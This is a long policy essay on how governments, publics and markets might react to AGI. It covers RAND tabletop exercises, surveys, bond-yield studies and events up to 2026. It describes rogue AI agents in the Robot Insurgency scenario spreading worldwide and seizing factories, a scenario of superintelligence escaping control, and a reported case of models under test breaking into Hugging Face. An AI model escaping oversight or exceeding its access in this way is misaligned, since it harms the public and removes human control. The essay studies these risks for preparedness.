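Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the scenario, the participants learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide, begun taking over factories, and don't communicate with anyone.

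The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and move to block further Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's cooperation at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

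The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. A government that wrongly blamed Beijing on the first day might therefore antagonise the country whose help it needed most. This is probably the most useful result in the series, because it shows how an early mistake could rule out a later option.

The exercise may even make the problem look easier than it would be. In the second turn, players learn from the briefing who was responsible. In a real crisis, evidence would arrive in pieces and experts would dispute it, and Khong found that officials tend to hold on to their first idea of what kind of situation they are in. People at an exercise called Day After AGI also have good reason to suspect an AI from the start, whereas real officials might not consider that possibility for days.

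The scenario has become less far-fetched since 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The same month, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held an exercise for members of two U.S. House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* cites the incident as one reason for the exercise.

RAND's participants didn't know whom to blame for the attack, so they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable systems but doubted that the government could do it. The government would have to work with the companies that make and operate the machines,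 some of them abroad, and participants didn't know how. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker really was a rogue AI that had spread so widely.

### Old remedies for a new threat

The participants in Robot Insurgency fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors when they needed to identify infrastructure to protect. Something similar happened in Viral Uplift, RAND's scenario about biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons.

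The participants disagreed about whether AI made existing biological threats somewhat worse or changed them completely. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. According to a summary by another organisation, ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), they doubted that anyone could contain the AI capabilities themselves, so they emphasised resilience, including more medical countermeasures. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

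Health officials wanted better disease surveillance long before anyone worried about AI, and it would also help against a natural pandemic, so it is a sensible choice when the threat is uncertain. Its history also suggests that a government surprised by AGI would first turn to its existing plans for pandemics, cyberattacks and wars, much as Congress turned to education bills already in progress when Sputnik was launched. Those plans would be most useful if AGI caused a familiar kind of emergency, and less useful if it began replacing office workers without doing anything alarming.

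### Five futures in Ottawa

Participants in a Canadian exercise considered several possible futures. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry, met in Ottawa on 26 March 2025.

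The five scenarios for 2030 differed in how capable AI had become, how well people could control it, and how many leading developers there were. Three involved superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

| Scenario | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI barely improves but becomes easier to control | Misuse | Encourage adoption and strengthen cyberdefences |
| AI is advanced but falls short of AGI, and society becomes vulnerable to its failures | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
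| Two or more controllable superintelligences compete | War at great speed | International cooperation to prevent conflict |
| One group controls the only superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves everyone |
| Superintelligence escapes control | The end of humanity | International cooperation to stop anyone from building it |

The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for all five scenarios, including the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. This is reasonable advice, but it was an almost automatic result of spending a day on dangerous scenarios. The organisers picked the scenarios to bring out neglected risks, and asked participants to set aside which were most likely. The recommendations also draw on background literature, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that not every participant necessarily agrees with them.

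The table gives conflicting advice for different futures. If AI has stalled, the government should remove obstacles to its use, but if superintelligence may be close and uncontrollable, the government should help prevent anyone from building it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota try to reconcile these aims by promoting reliable tools while limiting AI's role in areas such as nuclear launch decisions. But a government might not know which future it is in, much like the players in Robot Insurgency who didn't know whether to prepare for war with China or ask for its help.

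### A game with opponents

In RAND's exercises, all the participants are on the same side, and nobody plays the Chinese government or the AI company. The second turn follows the script regardless of what participants recommended in the first, so a group that gave bad advice would not find out.

In Intelligence Rising, a longer game that grew out of a free-form exercise in 2018, players do have opponents. Teams represent the United States, China and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, each trying to develop "radically transformative" AI. They choose research projects and policies, make or break deals, and deal with the consequences of the other teams' actions.

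The people who run the game have reviewed 43 sessions over four years. They found that races between teams made the simulated world less stable, and that stealing or sabotaging a rival's AI was a recurring concern. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Players usually had to cooperate to avoid catastrophe, even though they had strong reasons to compete.

The rules partly explain these results, because a game in which everyone is trying to build the same powerful technology will produce races. The teams' behavior during the races is better evidence, since they often found it hard to cooperate even though the rules allowed it. But players face no real consequences for breaking a treaty, and the findings come largely from the facilitators' own experience of running the game.

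International cooperation came up in all these exercises. All four Robot Insurgency groups thought it was vital against a rogue AI and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up beforehand. The agreement across exercises is weaker evidence because the organisers belong to a fairly small field and read each other's work. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, for example, cite *AI 2027* and publications by Matt Chessen, one of the researchers behind Two Moonshots.

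### What the exercises are good for

Girven says the goal of RAND's series is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues likewise recommend games for exploring a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are connected. Their report has no section on limitations, but they call it an initial view and say its list of capabilities is not exhaustive. They also say they need enough runs of a scenario before they can judge which policies are best.

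Exercises are a good way to find missing plans. If former deputy secretaries can't work out how to order a shutdown of infected machines, either no plan exists or the people who would need it don't know about it, and both problems are worth fixing. But RAND's method is meant to identify capabilities participants wished they had, which makes gaps easy to find. The number of gaps is therefore a poor measure of how unprepared the government is.

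Crisis exercises are also useful for showing why people disagree. In Two Moonshots, an argument about whether to speed up American AI was partly about whether the first country to build AGI would keep its lead. Researchers could study that question now, before anyone has to answer it quickly in a crisis.

Two past exercises give some support to using games in this way. In September 1964, senior American officials took part in a war game called Sigma II, which suggested that bombing North Vietnam would not make it give up. President Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign the next year, and North Vietnam kept fighting. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic that began in China. It exposed confusion over which agency was in charge and shortages of protective equipment, and both problems appeared again within months during Covid-19. People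 remember these two games because they turned out to be right, so we can't use them to estimate how often games are right. But they show that officials can learn about a problem in an exercise and still fail to act on it.

The exercises can't be used to estimate the probability of real events. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down vulnerable systems, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 5/6 that the next group will too. At best, this is the chance that similar people given the same script would say the same thing. It doesn't measure how likely the attack is, or how likely a real cabinet would be to order a shutdown while hospitals and banks warned that it would ruin them.

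A real cabinet might also be quite different from the participants. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one group consisted entirely of officials. RAND invited many participants because they had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, though it also wanted some who weren't technical experts. Ministers who had barely thought about AI might take longer to believe what they were told, or might trust the wrong person too readily.

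RAND could get stronger evidence by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. Smith and colleagues plan something close to this, such as giving future participants a way to identify the attacker quickly. If those groups settled on a response sooner than groups without it, RAND would have a better reason to recommend paying for that capability than participants' requests for it. The four existing runs don't allow a clean comparison because the team adjusted the scenario between them.

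### The missing public

RAND's simulated security meetings have no player representing the public, and only two of the four Robot Insurgency groups chose to discuss how ordinary people would react. In the first turn, they concentrated on preventing panic, which disaster researchers think officials fear too much. In the second, they discussed how people might protect themselves and disagreed about what to encourage. Some thought a threat on this scale might call for something like civil defence, with civilians even destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

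This is useful evidence of what officials and analysts expect from the public, but it doesn't show whether people would smash delivery robots, stay at home or go to work as usual. Crimson Contagion had the same limitation. An exercise played by officials could reveal a shortage of masks, but it could not show that most people would stop going to shops before anyone ordered them to.

RAND has begun to look at groups outside government. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on five tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research to argue that governments probably can't manage the risks of transformative AI in time by themselves. They suggest that large customers and insurers could reward safer developers, while employers, unions and community organisations could retrain workers and give people credible information. These are proposals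 rather than predictions, and a union whose members were losing their jobs to AI might prefer to strike.

RAND could run its exercises with nurses, shopkeepers and truck drivers instead of former officials. It would learn more about what worries them, and perhaps which instructions they would refuse to follow. But the participants would still be guessing, as survey respondents do, how they would behave in a situation they had never faced.

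## What surveys and market prices say about expectations

RAND's simulated cabinets had no one playing the public, but pollsters have been asking people about AI for years. Their answers matter because a society that expects AGI should be less shocked when it comes. Investors' behaviour may also reflect their expectations, since anyone who expects enormous growth or a catastrophe has a reason to save less.

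### When people expect AGI

American adults have given surprisingly early dates for AGI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) presents the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute runs with nationally representative samples. In 2023, respondents' median guess was two years until AGI and five years each until superintelligence, human-level AI and sentient AI.

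Those two years ended in 2025 without general agreement that AGI had arrived. But the medians leave out everyone who said "never", which can make them much earlier. Suppose six people out of ten answer 1, 2, 2, 3, 10 and 50 years, and the other four say never. The median of the six numbers is 2.5 years, but the median for all ten people is somewhere between 10 and 50. Respondents may also have been unsure what they were predicting. They put AGI three years before "human-level AI", although many researchers use the two terms for nearly the same thing.

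Experts' answers are unstable too, varying with both the year of the survey and the wording of the question. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for even odds of high-level machine intelligence, and a similar survey in 2023 gave 2047. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected machines that could beat people at every task by 2047, but did not expect machines that could do every job until 2116.

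The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by defining AGI precisely. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave the same probability but expected it in 2047.

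Quoting 2050 as the experts' date makes AGI sound closer than they think it is, because that date assumes AGI will arrive this century. Half of 80% is 40%, so their answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050. On the same assumption they gave a 75% chance by 2065, which is 60% overall, so even odds fall in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because it multiplies medians from two different questions.)

The panelists were also predicting when other panelists would agree that a system met the definition, which could be long after it did. Questions framed this way are easy to misreport. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report because of an error involving such a question.

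The institute also surveys members of the public, who expect slower progress than the other two groups.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours? | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| How large will AI's impact be by 2040, on a scale up to 10? | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Will AI's impact on the US be positive over the next 20 years? | 42.0% say yes | 57.5% say yes | 69.8% say yes |

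On forecaster Nate Silver's impact scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Experts and superforecasters who answered both times had raised their estimates by 0.20 and 0.39 points respectively since the summer of 2025, while the public's estimates had barely changed.

The public seems to expect AGI soon in one survey and to expect little from it in the other. The samples and years differ, but the results may also be compatible. Someone can believe that AGI is two years away and still expect little from it if they think "AGI" means a better chatbot. That person might not be surprised by an announcement of AGI but would be surprised to lose their job to it.

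The experts and superforecasters could be surprised as well. The panel also forecast the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and each of the three groups' median forecasts was between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

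### What people feel and want

More Americans are worried about AI than excited by it. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew asked a similar question in 25 countries that year. The share who were more concerned than excited ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy, with a median of 34%. Predictions of a single worldwide reaction to AGI therefore look doubtful.

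Survey design affects these results too. In 2024 Pew asked whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, and 17% of the public and 56% of AI experts said yes. The Forecasting Research Institute found nearly the same share among experts, but 42% among the public. Pew let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, and about a third of the public did. The institute's public respondents may also be atypical, because they regularly answer questions about AI for a forecasting panel.

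Many people say they want strict limits on AI. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. However, respondents lose nothing by supporting a ban in a survey, and neither survey asked them to give up an AI tool they liked or to pay higher prices.

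### Tools, brains and friends

People's first response to AGI will probably depend on what they compare it to. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. After removing answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors and sorted most of these into 20 groups.

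People most often compared AI to a tool or a brain (10% each), followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). About 1% compared it to a god, and 0.5% to a thief.

Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score the metaphors. They counted a metaphor as human-like if "he" or "she" fitted the description better than "it", and scored its warmth and competence by how close its meaning was to lists of words for qualities such as friendliness or skill. Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and average warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People used more metaphors of teachers, friends and assistants, and fewer of computers and search engines.

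AI models became much more capable during those months, so the small fall in perceived competence suggests that people's metaphors reflected their experience of talking to chatbots more than the technology's abilities. The sample matched the American population on gender, ethnicity, education and age, but consisted of people who do paid studies online. Different people answered each month, so the trends don't show that any individual changed their mind.

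Cheng and colleagues found that people's metaphors for AI modestly helped explain how much they trusted it. Demographics and AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. If the trend towards metaphors of friends and teachers has continued, many people would trust AGI more than they would an unfamiliar machine. That could make the first weeks calmer, but it could also make people angrier if the system then did something harmful.

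### The interest rate test

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money when they misjudge the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) can therefore show how soon investors expect transformative AI.

Suppose a woman spends $100 this year. The more she has to spend, the less an extra dollar is worth to her, and if her spending doubles, that dollar is worth half as much. She also wants 1% extra for waiting a year. The interest rate she would need before lending money depends on what she expects.

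- If she expects to spend $101 next year, she needs 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.02 dollars back for each dollar lent, a real interest rate of 2%.
- If AI is about to make everyone 30% richer, she needs 1.30 × 1.01 = 1.31 dollars, a rate of 31%. She will have plenty next year, so she would rather spend now.
- If growth stays at 1% but there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone before the loan is due, she needs 1.02 ÷ 0.9 = 1.13 dollars, a rate of 13%.

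When most people think like this, few want to lend and many want to borrow, so the interest rate rises until lending matches borrowing. Economists write this as *r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*, where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience (including the risk of death), *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* is how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. In the example, *σ* is 1.

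Hopes of abundance and fears of extinction push rates in the same direction, so we can't infer from rates whether investors expect abundance or extinction. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in January 2023, real rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

The test is less sensitive than the figure of 31% suggests. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will jump to 30% in ten years and a 90% chance that it will stay at 1%. If it jumps, everyone will be so rich by year 30 that a repayment then will be worth almost nothing to them. The price of a 30-year bond therefore falls by only about a tenth today. Spread over 30 years, this raises the annual rate from 2% to about 2.35%, a change that could easily have another cause. A 50% chance of the jump would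 raise the rate to about 4.3%.

Rates for a shorter period starting several years ahead are more revealing. The Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* cites a Bloomberg figure from May 2026 that put the five-year real interest rate starting five years later at about 2%. Under the same assumptions as before, a 10% chance of 30% growth throughout those five years would put that rate at about 3.6%. So unless something else was holding rates down, bond investors probably thought the chance of explosive growth in the early 2030s was below 10%.

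Chow and colleagues list several reasons why people who expect AGI might not save less. If AI might make people either much richer or much poorer, they may save more as a precaution. If people mainly care about being richer than their neighbours, growth that enriches everyone gives them no reason to save less. Money could also stay valuable to the rich if AI invented new products for them to buy, such as expensive treatments that add decades to life. None of these would stop people from saving less if they expected extinction, though someone who thought they had a chance of surviving a disaster might save for it.

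The evidence that growth and real interest rates are correlated comes from inflation-linked bonds and from forecasts covering 89 countries. It is fairly good evidence about ordinary growth, but nobody has observed an economy whose investors expected 30% growth.

### Bond yields when new models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US government bond yields fall when companies release major AI models. Yields should rise if impressive new models made investors expect explosive growth or extinction. The paper's July 2026 revision examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for around six weeks.

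To test whether this was chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and checked how often those dates produced changes as large. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after allowing for the many bonds tested, the probability was about 4%. With a 30-day window it was 13%, which is not very convincing.

Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether the median AGI date predicted by users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it moved earlier, and showed no significant change around the 13 where it moved later. This supports the idea that investors were reacting to news about AI progress. Under a simple economic model, investors would have responded to the average release by lowering either their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points,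 or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points.

It would be strange if good news about AI made people expect less growth. The total fall in yields is also hard to believe. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) calculates from an earlier version of the results that AI releases in 2023 and 2024 would together have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when those yields averaged about 4.25%.

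Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 models, including 23 open ones, which anyone could download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models but rose by about as much around the release of open ones. Across all 47, the effect was roughly zero. Forecasts of AGI's arrival moved similarly around both kinds of release, so expectations about AGI alone can't easily explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Investors may care who will profit from AI, or the release dates may coincide with other news. The second possibility is a serious concern because the windows overlap so much, with 16 of Andrews and Farboodi's 30 dates in 2025 alone.

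Economists have also proposed reasons why yields might fall even if investors expect AGI to speed up growth. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate drops to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in such models, AI's gains can go mostly to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer. However, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that rates would rise well before the technology arrived if people's share of AI labour depended on their wealth. Whether expecting AGI raises or lowers rates therefore depends on who gets the gains, which nobody knows.

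*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers a simpler explanation. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, so the government could pay its debts more easily and its bonds would be safer. The ten-year yield fell by 0.066 percentage points in the three days around 17 events, and expected inflation also fell. Both fit this explanation. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default, which one might expect to fall if investors thought the debt had become safer.

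By 2026 commentators were using AI to explain rising yields as well. A Reuters columnist suggested that bond markets were responding to huge spending on AI, although inflation caused by oil prices had also played a part. Companies that borrow to build data centres can push up rates even if no lender has thought about AGI. Federal Reserve officials have debated what AI will do to interest rates, as Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note. If people can attribute both rising and falling yields to AI, it is hard to infer much from either about when investors expect AGI.

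Other prices and spending suggest different expectations. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), as summarised by Andrews and Farboodi, argues that technology companies' spending implies expectations of high growth, with large uncertainty. These companies and bond investors could both be acting sensibly on different beliefs. In that case, AGI would surprise bond investors such as pension funds more than it would surprise the companies building it.

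### What people say and what they do

We could know what people expect and still not know how they would behave. Cheng and colleagues collected metaphors partly because people are poor at describing their own attitudes to technology. For example, some people treat computers as social beings but deny seeing them as human-like.

The gap between how people expect to react and how they do react can be large when the situation is unfamiliar. The psychologists Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance (2001) asked young women how they would respond if a male interviewer asked them sexually harassing questions. About two thirds said they would refuse to answer at least one. The researchers then arranged interviews for what the applicants thought was a real job, and every woman who was asked such questions answered all of them. Women who imagined the interview mostly expected to feel angry, but those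 who went through it were more often afraid.

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90% of those that replied said no. The comparison isn't perfect, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple. Still, people were more accommodating in person than on paper, where refusing was easy.

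The same could happen with AGI. Someone who tells a pollster that smarter-than-human AI should be illegal might still use it at work because her manager expects it and her colleagues already do. People can also change their behavior more than they would have predicted, as in March 2020, when many stopped going to shops before governments told them to. Studies that ask people to imagine news of alien microbes have the same weakness, since people may mispredict how they would react.

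People predict their own behaviour better when the action is familiar and under their control. In the Census Bureau's survey, American firms forecast their use of AI six months ahead almost exactly, but they were predicting whether they would buy a product their competitors already had. Pollsters could get more reliable answers by asking what people have already done because of AI, such as changing a degree course, moving savings or joining a campaign.

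## Public and political reactions to AI from 2022 to 2026

Since 2022 people have gone on strike, blocked websites, sold shares and drafted laws because of AI. There is still no agreement that AGI exists, so many of them were responding partly to what they expected AI to become. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that such expectations could disrupt society before the technology does.

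### A break caused by expectation

Writers on AI often use "singularity" for the point at which machines improve so quickly that society changes beyond recognition. Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy in Prague, thinks the word covers two events that need not happen together. A technological singularity would be the arrival of the technology, while a social singularity would be a break in society caused by the belief that the technology is near. To count as a social singularity, the response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and slow regulators aren't enough.

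A prediction can therefore make itself false. If enough people believe superhuman AI is five years away, their governments may ban the research, and then it won't arrive in five years. But Jedlička also accepts that people might ignore the warnings and get superhuman AI anyway, and he thinks the timing is very hard to predict. His theory is hard to refute because it fits both outcomes, but we can test it in a limited way by asking whether anyone has acted differently because of what they expected.

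Jedlička bases his argument on several social mechanisms, meaning causes that recur when societies meet new technology. One is interpretation. People act on what they believe about AI, much as depositors who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. A woman who thinks AI cost her a job may campaign against it even if she lost the job because her employer made a bad investment.

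Beliefs matter more once organised groups act on them, a process Jedlička calls mobilisation. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose wages or profits depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or control over their lives, forming blocs that would define themselves against each other. He adds that many workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

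Early choices can also become very hard to undo. In 1846, Britain's Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and the winning width spread because railway companies wanted their trains to fit each other's tracks. Jedlička expects current decisions about AI, such as whether companies let anyone download their models, to be similarly hard to reverse.

The same technology will also arrive in countries with different political systems. He thinks the European Union's worker protections might soften job losses, and that China's Communist Party can control both how AI is used and what people say about it. The United States leaves much more to companies. If he is right, there won't be a single worldwide reaction to predict.

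His last two mechanisms come from psychology. People become attached to things that respond to them. In one study he cites, children bonded within days with robots that offered touch and warmth but couldn't speak. But people also show "reactance", an urge to win back a freedom they feel someone is taking away. An AI companion might lead one user to defend the technology, while another might feel watched and managed, and come to hate it.

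### The dispute over slow decline

Jedlička was answering researchers who expect AI to weaken humanity slowly, without a dramatic takeover. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI could replace people as workers, then as makers of culture, and finally as citizens whose consent a government needs. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh described a "perfect storm" in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights build on one another until society collapses.

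Jedlička objects that these accounts include feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better. In them, people hardly resist as their jobs and institutions decay. Another model he criticises, in which AI improves itself, explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. He finds such passivity implausible because disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance.

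Kulveit and colleagues answer that security forces equipped with AI could put down a revolution, a possibility Jedlička mentions only briefly. I think this is their best argument in the dispute, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and many revolutions succeeded because soldiers refused to shoot. If AI did most of the work and the policing, people might resist as fiercely as Jedlička expects and still lose. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether they would resist early enough.

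### The Luddites and the threshing machines

Jedlička's main precedents are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. He offers them as a guide to what can happen and doesn't claim that the same will happen with AI.

Jedlička describes the Luddites as opponents of the power loom, which is true of Lancashire in 1812. But the movement began in Nottinghamshire, where knitters broke stocking frames, a machine then over 200 years old, because they were angry at employers who used them to make shoddy goods with cheap, untrained labour. This supports Jedlička's argument that people often react less to an invention than to the economic conditions that come with it. The Luddites did not stop textile machinery from spreading. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government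 sent about 12,000 soldiers, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

The Swing rioters also suffered harsh punishment, but they achieved more. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whom Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots. Many farmers had never been keen on the machines, which saved them little money because labour was so cheap. AI companies are far more committed to AI than those farmers were to threshing machines.

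Both cases are good evidence that people may revolt when a machine threatens their living. They are weaker evidence for a social singularity, because the knitters and labourers were reacting to machines that employers already used. The cases are also handpicked. The Luddites come to mind easily because their name became a word for people who resist machines, but telephones and refrigerators spread without similar revolts.

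A closer precedent is the biologists' pause of 1974, when Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but they feared future harm. Laboratories complied, and the next year attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. But only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and most relied on public grants, so the pause was much easier to keep than one among competing companies would be.

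### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people signed up within five days. Its model was only modestly better than those software developers could already use, so the surprise came mostly from public access. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the block in May. Italy's data protection regulator forced OpenAI to suspend the service there at the end of March, and OpenAI restored it about four weeks later.

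Hollywood writers went on strike in May 2023, partly over AI. Their contract that September barred studios from making them use it. AI had replaced very few writers by then, so they were acting on what they expected to happen, while the studios still needed them. They are a better example for Jedlička than the Luddites, though pay was at least as important to the strike, and the contract covers only one industry.

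On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that seemed to rival leading American ones at a much lower cost, along with a technical paper. American share prices hardly responded for a week. Then, on 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors had changed their minds about how many chips AI would need, although the model itself had not changed since its release. By the end of June, Nvidia's shares had recovered and reached a new record.

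When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who were attached to the older model's manner complained so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

### Claims that AGI had arrived

Reactions came much faster in the autumn of 2026.

- 3 September: OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggests that it may be AGI.
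- 12 September: Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for a slower pace of AI development.
- 25 September: the United States announces an AI dialogue with China.
- 29 September: six companies sign a safety accord at the White House.
- 4 October: President Trump creates a "Super Intelligence Force".
- 22 November: Meta's chief AI officer warns that superintelligence is arriving.
- 3 December: officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord.

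AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said flatly that AGI had arrived. He had already said much the same in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more careful and wrote that AI research often surprises the people doing it.

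Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step work. It seems unlikely that Astra meets the charter's definition unless people score even lower on those tests.

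Outside critics quickly disputed Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), accused Huang of attempting a "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus offered a ten-point definition of AGI and thought Astra met one or two of the points. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that Australian specialists also objected.

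Governments had no official answer when OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review Brockman cited is voluntary and doesn't amount to clearance, and that Europe has no check before release.

When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI existed, the main result was an argument about what the term meant. American firms kept adopting AI at about the same slow rate. People had sensible reasons to stay calm. Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both stood to profit from the claim, and customers were getting a better version of a product they already knew.

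### Calls to slow down

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" drew a stronger response than the claims of AGI. He proposed that companies coordinate on the pace of progress and let outside evaluators work inside them, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to allowing the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

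Employees of AI companies also wrote a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It is harder to dismiss as advertising than an executive's essay, because workers who ask their own industry to hold back may lose money by doing so.

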